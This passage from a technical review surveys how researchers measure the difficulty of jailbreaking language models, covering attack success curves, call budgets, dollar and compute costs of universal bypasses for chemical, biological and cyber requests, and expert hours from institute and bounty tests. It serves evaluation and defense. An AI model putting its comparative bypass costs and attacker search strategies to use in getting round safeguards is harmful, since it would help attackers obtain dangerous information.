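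Biroli's data also show that the size of the test set affects the shape of the curve. Once attacks have succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve depends only on the chance of success on that request, and the share of requests still unbroken drops exponentially. Other researchers had reported this shift to an exponential drop as a property of the models. Biroli argues that it comes from having a finite list of requests, because it happened after fewer attempts when he used smaller random subsets of his 400. The last part of a measured curve may therefore reflect a single request.

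All these forecasts assume that attempts are independent and that each request keeps the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues note that this rules out adaptive attacks. A forecast from repeated static attempts is of little use for predicting the success of an attacker who changes approach after the fiftieth failure. The formulas also imply that every request eventually succeeds if repeated enough times. This is an assumption, because no finite test can distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in a million attempts.

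### Attacks under the same limit

The curves of two attacks can also cross. On GPT-4.1 mini, Feng et al. found that the random alterations of Best-of-N did worse than a trained attack on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. He et al. tested this more widely in August 2026 by rerunning 11 published attacks under the same limit of 100 calls to the target model per request, a protocol they call Fair-ASR. They chose calls to the target as the common measure because every attack has to make them, outsiders can count them, and each one gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Refusals and warm-up attempts count towards the limit. The protocol records calls to the attacker's own models separately.

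The ranking excludes the three attacks that use a fixed set of templates because they run out of new prompts after five or eight calls. The table shows the average attack success rate of the other eight across five models, on 100 harmful requests.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
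| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 6.8% | 26.6% | 34.4% | 44.6% | 60.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
| AutoDAN | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 5.6% | 17.4% | 23.6% | 30.2% | 39.8% |

ReNeLLM had the highest success rate at every call budget, but the ranking of the other attacks changed with the budget. PAIR was last with one call, third with five and sixth with 100. TAP was second at small budgets and fell to fourth at larger ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a different set of 200 requests, TAP succeeded on 60.5% after five calls and Best-of-N on 43.5%, but after 100 calls Best-of-N led with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. Some of the gaps are small and the margins of error overlap, so any single gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

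More complicated attacks did not always do better when every attack had the same limit on calls to the target. One set of eight fixed templates averaged a 90.7% success rate on the 200 requests, higher than every other attack except ReNeLLM reached with 100 calls. ReNeLLM's lead came partly from calls to the attacker's own model, which the limit does not count. To reach 60% on Llama 3.1 8B, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target and about 17 to the attacker's model, while PAIR needed 13 to the target and 7 to the attacker's model.

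The success rates in the table depend on the target models and on the judge, which was an automated classifier. A smaller comparison by He and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a stricter judge and a limit of 20 calls. Best-of-N averaged 7.0%, while ReNeLLM and TAP were almost tied at 35.3% and 35.0%. At 15 calls, TAP had been slightly ahead. Because both the judge and the models changed, it's unclear how much of the drop from the earlier figures came from better safeguards.

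### Putting the cost into the score

A curve takes more space to report than a single figure, and *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, from October 2026, tries to fit the number of calls into the ASR itself. Each request gets the score

$$Z_i = \max\left\{0,\; S_i - c\left(\frac{K_i}{N}\right)^2\right\}$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $K_i$ is the number of calls after the first, $N$ is the maximum number of such calls, and $c$ sets the size of the penalty. The average over all requests is the cost-aware ASR. The experiments use $c = 0.2$. A success on the first call then scores 1, one that takes half the allowance scores 0.95, and one that uses all of it scores 0.8.

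With that setting, the score adds little to the ASR. PAIR's ASRs on three open-weight models were 17%, 31% and 60%, and its cost-aware scores were 13.6%, 24.8% and 48.0%. Each score is exactly 0.8 times the ASR because the experiment counted every PAIR success as taking the full 20 rounds, so the scores add no information about PAIR. GCG's scores were about 84% or 85% of its ASRs, and a single-step attack's scores equaled its ASRs.

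The penalty reversed the ranking of PAIR and the single-step attack on two of the models, where PAIR had a higher ASR but a lower cost-aware score. On one of them, PAIR scored 24.8% and the single-step attack scored 25.0%, and a penalty of 0.19 instead of 0.2 would have kept PAIR ahead.

The scale of the penalty also makes attacks hard to compare. PAIR's figures imply that $N$ is each attack's own limit, which was 20 rounds for PAIR and 250 for GCG. Twenty further calls would then lower PAIR's score for that request by a fifth and GCG's by about a tenth of one percent, although the provider would see 20 more suspicious prompts in either case. Raising the limit could also improve the score of an attack that stops as soon as it succeeds.

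A larger $c$ would separate quick attacks from slow ones more sharply, and at $c = 1$ a success on the last permitted call would add nothing to the score. A low score could then mean either few successes or slow ones. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* recommends reporting the ordinary ASR alongside the new score, which would let readers tell the two cases apart.

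## How much money or computing does a bypass cost?

Counting an attacker's calls treats every call as equally expensive. In practice, a long answer from a large model can cost many times as much as a short one from a small model. The simplest correction is to add up everything the attacker spends, on failures as well as successes, and divide by the number of successes. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* calls the result the expected cost per success. If $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of an attempt and ASR is the share of attempts that succeed, then

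$$\text{expected cost per success} = \frac{\bar{c}}{\mathrm{ASR}}$$

Irregular, a company that tests AI models on cyberattack tasks, proposed the measure for tests of capability, but the same arithmetic applies to bypasses. One model solved a cryptography task in 1.7% of its runs, at an average of $3.81 per run. Even at that low rate, anyone willing to keep repeating the task could expect a solution for about $224. The average has to include failed runs, which continued to the limit. Successful runs cost only $2.87 each because the model stopped when it reached the goal.

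If no attempt succeeds, the formula divides by zero. Irregular recommends stating how much the testers spent before they stopped, since a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one that testers abandoned after $2. The company also warns that cost matters most for attackers who can retry freely and need only one success. A state-backed group attacking one well-guarded target may care more about succeeding in the first few attempts, because a failure could expose it. People trying to get past a model's safeguards fall between these two cases, because their failed attempts cost little but the developer may notice them and close the account.

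### Cost relative to an undefended model

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compare the cost per success against a defended model with the cost against the same model without the defense. For each attack they take the average effort per request, $\bar{b}$, and divide it by the share of requests bypassed. The ratio between the two models is their Defense Robustness Index (DRI):

$$\mathrm{DRI} = \frac{\bar{b}_{\text{defended}}/\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{defended}}}{\bar{b}_{\text{undefended}}/\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{undefended}}}$$

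An index of 1 means that the defense adds nothing to the attacker's effort, which is counted in conversation turns, separate attempts or rounds of search, depending on the attack. The index doesn't measure money, so it can't show which attack is cheapest.

Dividing the average number of attempts by ASR can make a defense's measured effect much larger. In a test with a limit of ten attempts per request, the defense, also called TRACE, raised the average number of attempts on Llama 3.1 8B from 3.5 to 8.0, a little more than double. It also cut the share of requests bypassed from 90.8% to 38.3%, so the attempts per success rose from about 3.9 to 20.9, more than five times as many.

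Across seven multi-turn attacks, TRACE's index ranged from 3.1 to 122, and TRACE beat six other defenses on all but one attack. Miah and colleagues used 120 requests, so the 1.7% ASR behind the 122 corresponds to two successes. One more success would have cut the index to about 81, and one fewer would have doubled it to over 240. The index is also a ratio, so it doesn't show the actual cost of an attack. If the undefended model costs a few cents to break, a hundredfold increase brings the cost to a few dollars.

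### The price of a universal bypass

Timm and colleagues put a dollar figure on finding one universal bypass, again with a threshold of 75% of a domain's requests. They imagine a thrifty attacker who goes through a pool of candidate attacks in random order. The attacker tries each candidate eight times and drops it unless at least four attempts succeed. Candidates that survive this screen get a confirmation test, which brings the total to 103 attempts, and the attacker stops at the first one that passes. The expected cost is

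$$\text{cost} = \bar{c}\,\left[K_1 + \bar{s}\,(K - K_1)\right] \times \frac{V}{W} \times R$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average price of an attempt, $K_1 = 8$ is the size of the screen, $K = 103$ is the size of the confirmation test, $\bar{s}$ is the share of candidates that pass the screen, $V$ is the number of candidates, $W$ is the expected number of them that would pass both tests, and $R$ is a correction for near-duplicates.

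The price per attempt is calculated from the tokens used and the developer's published price. The term in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. The smallest test size that can distinguish a bypass that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% is 103, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker bypass and an 80% chance of accepting the stronger one.

The attacker should expect to try $V/W$ candidates per bypass. Each candidate adds to $W$ its probability of passing both tests, reduced if its success rate is middling. A candidate that worked on exactly 75% of requests adds a little over 1/3, and one that worked on 90% adds almost 1.

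Suppose an attempt costs $0.05 and ten of 1,000 candidates are universal bypasses that are certain to pass both tests. The attacker screens each candidate with 8 attempts and makes 95 more on the 5% that pass, for an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate. The attacker expects to go through 100 candidates to find a bypass, so the average cost is $0.05 × 12.75 × 100, or about $64. Without the screen, each candidate would need all 103 attempts and the average cost would be $515. About half of the attackers who use the screen would find a bypass for less than $44.

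The correction for near-duplicates, $R$, compares the techniques used in each successful candidate. If $n$ equally good bypasses share on average a fraction $\rho$ of their techniques, then $R = 1 + (n-1)\rho$. Ten bypasses that share a ninth of their techniques give $R = 2$, which raises the cost in the example to about $128. Timm and colleagues reason that a model with ten versions of one weakness is less exposed than a model with ten unrelated weaknesses.

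Developers have good reason to care about near-duplicates, since one fix might close all ten bypasses. The correction is harder to justify as part of the attacker's costs. If ten in 1,000 candidates work, someone drawing at random finds a bypass after about 100 draws, however similar the ten are. The correction also grows with the number of bypasses. With the same overlap of a ninth, 100 bypasses in the pool would give a correction of 12, so the estimate would be 120 candidates, compared with 200 for ten bypasses. Ten times as many bypasses would lower the estimated cost by only 40%.

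### What the four models cost to break

The table shows the estimated cost of finding a universal bypass by random search in July 2026, for an attacker who uses the screen. Where the team found no universal bypass, the table gives a lower bound on the cost.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
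| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

An attacker who skipped the screen would pay between $719 and $954 for Grok outside biology, and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini.

FAR.AI's headline figures are lower, at $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, because the team calculated them differently. It divided the total spent on testing each model by the number of universal bypasses found, which gives the expected cost per universal bypass. The team counted any bypass that was universal in at least one of the five domains and did not correct for near-duplicates.

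The two methods can identify different domains as weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives a cost of $24 for Grok in cyber, its cheapest domain by the simple average. In the table, cyber is Grok's most expensive domain outside biology. The most likely explanation is that many of the cyber bypasses were near-duplicates or only just reached 75%, since only the table's method gives those less credit. The technical results do not support the announcement's claim that $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. No universal bypass worked on Grok 4.5 in biology, and the ones found at random tended to work in a single domain.

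These costs assume an attacker who combines techniques at random. When one experienced tester chose the combinations, 385 of 500 were universal bypasses for Grok in at least one domain, compared with 63 of 1,000 random ones. For Gemini, the counts were 231 of 500 and 18 of 1,000. The tester's candidates were about 12 times as likely to work on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini. An attacker with the same judgement would expect to test one or two candidates on Grok before finding a bypass. The tester did not tune the set to any model, so an attacker who did might have more success. The dollar figures leave out the value of the tester's time and experience, which could be the larger expense for an attacker without them.

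### How much the settings matter

Timm and colleagues changed each setting of the metric in turn and recalculated the costs. They used the median of the five domains for each model, so biology has almost no influence on the figures for Grok and Gemini. With the standard settings, the median cost is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. Screening each candidate with three attempts lowers these to $122 and $285. Screening with 30 raises them to $323 and $979, because the attacker wastes attempts on candidates that a few tries would have ruled out.

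The measured cost of a bypass depends heavily on how strict the confirmation test is. The team varied the margin that the test must be able to detect, which changed its size from 21 attempts to 441, and the cost rose roughly in proportion. A real attacker doesn't need statistical confirmation that a bypass works and could start asking the questions they want answered, so the true cost may be nearer the bottom of that range.

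Raising the threshold for a universal bypass lowered the estimated cost, even though fewer attacks meet a stricter threshold, because the confirmation test needs fewer attempts. By the published formula, the test shrinks from 142 attempts at a 60% threshold to 25 at a 90% threshold, and this saving outweighs the loss of candidates. The lower estimate therefore doesn't show that more reliable bypasses are cheaper to find.

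The models ranked in the same order under every setting, with Grok the cheapest to break, then Gemini, then the other two. This is good evidence for the ranking but much weaker for any particular price.

### The $14,200 lower bound

When testers find no universal bypass, as can happen with the strongest models, $W$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues get a lower bound by replacing the zero with about 3, because a pool expected to produce more than three successes has less than a 5% chance of producing none.

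The rest of the formula should still apply, and the screen should still save the attacker a lot of money. If almost no candidates pass it, the attacker makes about eight attempts per candidate, compared with 103 without a screen. If $14,200 is the right bound without a screen, the bound with one should be about $1,100, or roughly $1,760 if 5% of candidates pass. But the published bound is $14,200 with or without the screen, and it stays between $13,900 and $14,200 for all screens of 0 to 30 attempts.

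The printed formula can produce such a flat result only if nearly every candidate passes the screen. With a one-attempt screen, that would require an average ASR of about 98%, but no candidate reached 75% on these models. The bound is also identical for all four models, although the formula multiplies by each model's price per attempt. The published number therefore looks like a single figure for an attacker who never screens, used for all four models and listed beside the costs of attackers who do screen.

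When costs are calculated in the same way, the tests do not show the claimed difference of more than a hundredfold in the cost of breaking frontier models. Without a screen on either side, the bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is 15 to 20 times Grok's cost outside biology. With a screen on both sides, it would be about five to eleven times Grok's cost if hardly any candidates passed. The real gap could be far larger, because the bound is only a minimum and a bypass of the kind tested may not exist.

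In biology, the bound may also depend partly on the judge, which missed about a third of the answers that people had labelled successful. At that error rate, a bypass that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the threshold. The threshold could still be reached, since the same judge found ten universal bypasses in biology for the older Grok 4.3.

### What the price leaves out

All the prices assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues regard them as a way to compare models and don't claim they are absolute. The prices cover only static attacks, so the metric doesn't estimate what an adaptive attack would cost.

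The dollar cost of a bypass also depends on the price per attempt. If a developer doubled the price of its model and changed nothing else, the measured strength of its safeguards would double too. API prices tend to fall, so an unchanged safeguard will look weaker each year. Irregular suggests reporting token counts alongside dollars so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

It is also unclear how much a bypass must cost to stop an attacker. Timm and colleagues label a safeguard weak if a universal bypass costs less than $500 and strong if it costs more than $5,000. Irregular recommends basing such limits on the resources of the attackers of concern. A $5,000 cost may deter a curious individual but is unlikely to deter a funded group planning to make a weapon. The attacker also pays to find the bypass only once, and until the developer closes it, each further question costs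 only as much as one attempt.

### Counting computation

Researchers can avoid the problem of changing prices by measuring computing directly. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs when it runs a model. They borrow the idea from cryptography, where people judge a system by its work factor, the amount of computing needed to break it. Running a model with $N$ parameters on a text of $L$ tokens takes about

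$$C \approx 2NL$$

operations, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. Attacks that use a model's gradients, which show how changes to the input would change the output, need about twice as many again for each gradient calculation. The total for an attack includes the target, any model the attacker uses to write prompts, and the judge.

A *risk-compute curve* is a success-versus-budget curve with computing as the budget. It plots the share of requests for which the attacker bypasses the safeguards against the average computing used per request, as the number of queries allowed rises to ten. Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise the curve with the computing needed to bypass the safeguards for half the requests and a measure of how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computing.

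The table gives the computing, in trillions of operations, that each of three attacks needed to bypass the safeguards of open-weight models on half of 200 harmful requests. GCG uses the model's gradients to search for a string of text to add to the request. PAIR has a second model rewrite the request after each refusal, and the template attack wraps the request in ready-made texts. Tulu 3 appears at four stages of its training.

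| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before further training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, then trained on preferences | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, then reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
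| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The measure is most useful for comparing attacks. All three attacks bypassed every request on the first Tulu model within ten queries, so their ASRs are identical, but GCG used more than six times as much computing as the templates. For every model in the table, templates needed the least computing to bypass half the requests. An attacker can choose the method that needs the least computing, so GCG's greater needs do little to protect a model that templates can bypass.

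The Tulu results show that more training can weaken a safeguard. The model was hardest to break after it had learned from example answers, and each later stage made it cheaper to break with templates. ASR ranks the stages in the same order here, rising from 50% to 67% and then 90%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the later stages rewarded other goals and had few attacks in their training data.

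Breaking Qwen2.5 with GCG took about 20 times as much computing at 7 billion parameters as at half a billion, while breaking it with templates took less than three times as much. Much of the GCG increase comes from model size, because a model with about 15 times as many parameters needs about 15 times as much computing per token. The larger model did resist GCG better, with an ASR of 73% against 99% for the smaller one. But counting operations makes any larger model look safer, and counting dollars does the same for a more expensive model.

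Safety training on Qwen3 4B raised the computing needed for a PAIR attack from 31.3 to 44.8 trillion operations and hardly changed the amount needed for templates. But it made the model more vulnerable to GCG, whose ASR rose from 36% to 67%. The protection may not have carried over to GCG because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, while GCG produces strings that look nothing like it. Against PAIR, the model without safety training was harder to break than the safety-trained model at small computing budgets and easier at larger ones. The computing needed to attack the safety-trained model with templates also varied about fivefold between types of request, with harassment among those needing the most and cybercrime among those needing the least.

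The tenth model, Qwen3 8B, received strings that GCG had found on the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B. This saves the attacker the computing needed to search on the larger model, but only 15% of the requests succeeded. Most of the gain came in the first few steps, so searching longer on the small model did little to improve transfer.

None of these attacks took much computing in absolute terms. GCG, the most demanding, took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor for all 200 requests, or at most about three minutes per request. The reported totals probably leave out much of the judge's work. By the published formula and text lengths, a single verdict from the judge would take about 29 trillion operations, which is more than the reported total for several attacks. This omission matters most for the attacks that used the least computing.

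The larger obstacle is that the formula requires the number of parameters, which outsiders generally do not know for closed models. Ehghaghi and colleagues leave closed frontier models to future work and use the open Qwen3 8B as a stand-in for one. This is a reason to limit calls to the target instead, as He and colleagues did in Fair-ASR. Testers can still measure the computing that attackers do on their own machines. Attackers pay for a hosted model by the token, regardless of how much computing it uses, so the dollar cost better reflects what they spend on it.

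## How much time and skill does a bypass take?

The price of attempts leaves out the work of designing the attack. Testers measure that work in expert hours, the working time a skilled person needs to find a bypass. They usually count the time to the first universal bypass.

Developers often publish the total hours of attack that a safeguard survived, which is different from the time it takes to find one bypass. In one of Anthropic's tests, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking a classifier system and found one serious bypass, which took its finder 30 hours. The total also includes the time of everyone who failed.

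Estimating how long a bypass takes from total testing hours means assuming that every hour has the same small chance of producing one. The bypass in Anthropic's test was not universal, so the count of universal bypasses was zero. Replacing the zero with three, as Timm and colleagues did for their lower bound on cost, gives a minimum average of about 580 hours (1,736/3) per universal bypass. But testers learn as they go, so someone's ninetieth hour on a system is probably more productive than a newcomer's first. A total made up of many short efforts can therefore make a safeguard look stronger than it would be against one persistent person.

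Expert hours also don't show how much skill an attacker needs once a bypass exists. A specialist may need several days to find one, but a beginner can then copy the finished prompt in minutes. Schemes for rating individual bypasses score that skill separately, as ease of weaponization.

### Ten minutes against seven hours

Testers at the AI Security Institute pose as attackers and look for universal bypasses of leading companies' models. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compares two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass the older model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to bypass the newer model's, about 40 times as long. The bypasses got answers to 98% of biological misuse requests on the older model and 89% on the newer one.

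For the older model, however, the tester found and applied an attack that was already public, so the 10 minutes is the time needed to reuse a bypass, whereas the institute had to invent one for the newer model. The comparison leaves out the time spent inventing the public attack. If that took five hours, the newer model was only slightly harder to break from scratch. The 10 minutes is still the right figure for how quickly an attacker could bypass the older model's safeguards, since attackers can use public attacks too.

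The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that the success rates measure compliance and don't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

The institute also compared developers, types of request and forms of access. It measured how long it took to find a universal bypass that made a model give prohibited information with roughly the accuracy of a similar model without safeguards.

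| Comparison | Easier to bypass | Harder to bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Other harmful requests and biological misuse, same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Open-weight model and well-defended hosted model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

The largest of these gaps, a factor of 30, is between different types of request to the same model. Some developers run extra monitoring only for biological misuse, and the institute notes that categories with fewer innocent uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users. A developer could therefore accurately report that its model withstood five hours of expert attack, even though experts could bypass its safeguards in 10 minutes for other requests.

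Each of these times is one result for one system. The AI Security Institute presents them as illustrations of trends, not as a benchmark of particular models or developers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), whose team ran the tests, calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones.

Davies attributes the progress more to companies' investment in safeguards than to models becoming more capable. As evidence, the institute plotted models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, against how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. The $R^2$ was 0.097, meaning that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies describes the trend as positive but small. Greater capability can also help an attacker, because a capable model may understand messages that a weaker monitoring system cannot.

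The competition measured attack success rates, not hours, so it can't show directly whether more capable models take longer to bypass. The case for investment depends more on the 30-fold gap within one model, where capability was the same on both sides of the comparison.

### Newer results from the institute

The institute's 2026 results are for cyberattacks. According to the system card, or safety document, that OpenAI published with GPT-5.5 in April, the institute needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal bypass. The bypass worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

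Six hours is far longer than the 10 minutes the institute needed for requests outside biology a few months earlier. This may mean that strong protection has spread to cyber, although the earlier figure came from a different model and the institute didn't specify the type of request.

The institute also tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, with OpenAI fixing what the institute found each time. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal bypasses in the cyber domain in every round, often within hours. The testers had seen the exact wording of the policy and the monitoring system's reasoning, and they learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Real attackers would have none of this information and would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to close the reported bypasses before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar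 ones.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. OpenAI's headline figure was that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber bypass tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran regression tests, which check whether bypasses from earlier rounds still work. Neither result shows how long an expert would need to find a new bypass.

### Anthropic's paid testers

Anthropic has published more detail than the institute about its testers' hours. Its first large test is now mainly of historical interest, because the prototype being tested blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic and was never practical to deploy. Sharma and colleagues recruited testers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. They chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and an estimated 183 were active, defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked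 at least three times. The central estimate of 4,720 hours averages about 26 hours per active tester.

Nobody found a universal bypass, meaning one that got the model to answer all ten questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level of detail. When Sharma and colleagues required the same detail as an unguarded model, no report contained answers to more than five. Testers often earned their highest scores by exploiting the automated grading instead of defeating the classifiers, so these results may overstate what an attacker would have gained.

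A universal bypass had to get answers to all ten questions, so the time needed to find one depended largely on how hard the hardest questions were. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included an answer to the hardest.

Cunningham and colleagues later tested four systems with eight questions each. To count, an answer again needed at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. They called a bypass high-risk if it answered at least six questions and universal if it answered all eight. The first system was a practical version of the older design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies. The second used one classifier that read the reply together with the prompt. The third first screened the traffic with a classifier that used less compute, and the fourth used signals from inside the model for that first check.

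| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Universal bypasses | Hours to find a bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 on average (universal) |
| Combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 (universal) |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 on average (high-risk) |
| Screening with internal signals | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 (high-risk) |

The prototype of the older design survived thousands of hours of testing, but four testers reported universal bypasses of the practical version after an average of 27 hours, about as long as the average active tester had spent on the prototype. The prototype's very high refusal rate probably explains part of the difference. The later testers could also earn more, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000, compared with $15,000 for the prototype.

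The last system had the fewest high-risk bypasses per thousand attempts, the measure Cunningham and colleagues prefer because it depends less on the amount of testing than the others do. The fastest discovery time, for example, will usually be shorter among 13 discoveries than among two, even if the systems are equally strong. The last system did slightly worse than the two-stage one on average time to a high-risk bypass, at 30 hours against 33.

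One discovery is too few to show which system is stronger. If the last system had been as vulnerable per attempt as the two-stage one, testers would have found an average of about 1.7 high-risk bypasses in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. Before the two-stage trial, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and shifted the rewards towards universal bypasses. These changes should have made testers more efficient, so the same number of hours was a tougher test.

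Whether the last system had a universal bypass depends on the threshold. Anthropic counted a bypass as universal only if it got all eight answers, and found none. FAR.AI's threshold is 75% of requests, or six of the eight answers, and one tester took 30 hours to find a bypass that met it.

### Whose hours?

How much an hour of testing reveals depends on who does it. The active testers in Anthropic's first programme ranged from university professors and experienced contractors to motivated newcomers, but the total counts their hours equally. On the two-stage system, outside experts found the universal bypasses that the paid testers had missed.

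Prior knowledge makes a tester faster, but the recorded time doesn't include the hours spent gaining it. OpenAI brings back the same outside organisations for successive launches so that they don't start from scratch, and their testers build up techniques over time. If a tester spends 200 hours learning one company's safeguards and then breaks the next version in five, the recorded time is five hours, though an equally skilled newcomer might need 200. Davies adds that the institute's own attackers have become more sophisticated each time defenders improved. A bypass that takes the institute seven hours today might have taken the same team much longer two years ago, so safeguards can improve even when the recorded time stays the same.

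Pay affects how long people keep trying. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in its first programme, or about $20 per estimated hour. Skilled security testers could probably earn more elsewhere, and those who doubted they would win a reward had little reason to continue. Testers earned the full payment for an answer once it was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had no financial reason to improve it further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people with stronger incentives might have found more powerful attacks.

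Many people give up before they would have succeeded. More than half of those invited to the first programme were never active. The average active tester spent about 25 hours, while one person later needed 100 hours to find a universal bypass of the combined classifier.

Even the count of hours is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into fixed periods and counted each period in which a tester used the system, then adjusted the result using testers' own reports of their hours. Their 90% interval is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high. In the later tests, the people who found the bypasses reported how long each one took.

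### When a program does the searching

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal bypasses of the best-defended systems, including classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing. The time a system withstands human testing is therefore a poor measure of its safety against such attacks. Experts have to build the attack program only once, and running it against another system may take little of their time. After that, the attack is limited by computing power, the number of attempts and how quickly the developer notices them.

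Experts sometimes do better than automated search. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time looking for universal bypasses of GPT-5.6. With the best one it found, the model completed 10.0% of the tasks in a set of cybersecurity exercises, compared with 83.0% when OpenAI turned off the blocking. Further safeguards cut the 10.0% to zero. Meanwhile, the institute's experts, who had inside information about the safeguards, found effective bypasses within hours. Machine time therefore can't be converted to expert time at a fixed rate, and testers need to report both.

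### Turning hours into money

Putting a price on the hours would allow a comparison with the cost of attempts. If a tester works $h$ hours at a wage of $w$ and spends $c$ on attempts and computing, the cost of the bypass is

$$\text{cost} = hw + c$$

At an illustrative wage of $150 an hour, and ignoring $c$, the institute's 10-minute bypass costs $25 and its seven-hour bypass costs $1,050. The 30-hour bypass of Anthropic's last system costs $4,500. FAR.AI calls a safeguard strong if a bypass costs more than $5,000, so this system falls just short. At $200 an hour the same bypass costs $6,000, so the choice of wage alone would change the label.

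The total hours can also be priced in more than one way. Anthropic paid testers $95,000 in its first programme, but the same 4,720 hours might have cost $708,000 at a professional rate of $150 an hour. Neither figure is the price of a universal bypass, because the testers didn't find one.

The labour cost of a bypass can differ greatly from the cost of a random search. For GPT-5.6 Sol, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of a universal bypass at more than $14,000, based on known techniques. The institute often needed only hours to find a universal cyber bypass of GPT-5.6, and ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour would cost $1,500. The two figures don't describe quite the same target, because the institute's testers had access that outsiders lack and OpenAI had worked to close their bypasses by launch. Still, an estimate based on known techniques gives little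 assurance against someone who can invent a new one.

Estimating the cost of a bypass from an expert's wage also assumes that the attacker can hire the expert. Many people with the necessary skill would refuse any amount of money to help someone build a weapon, and a lone attacker may not know anyone to ask. That attacker lacks the skill and may not be able to buy it. The wage may also be irrelevant for an expert who wants to misuse the model personally, because the bypass takes only spare time.

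A price also doesn't reflect how the hours are divided among people. A hundred people working for one hour each cost the same as one person working for a hundred hours, but the group may finish in an afternoon without finding a bypass, while the one person may take weeks and find one. Those weeks also give the developer time to notice the attempts and close the account.

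## Is the output of a bypass useful to the attacker?

Attempts, dollars and expert hours measure how hard a bypass is to achieve, but some successful bypasses produce nothing useful to the attacker. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answered a harmful request with an enthusiastic promise to help, followed by the question cut into pieces. Two common judges scored this as a complete success.

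A judge can check a response for four things:

- whether the model complied with the request
- whether it answered the question that the attacker asked
- whether the content is specific and correct
- whether the content adds to what the attacker already had

A model might comply but answer a different question, or answer the right question with precise instructions that don't work. It might also give working instructions that anyone could find in a library. Judges now check for more of these problems than they used to, but few check whether an answer is correct, and hardly any consider what the attacker already had.

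### From refusal phrases to rubrics

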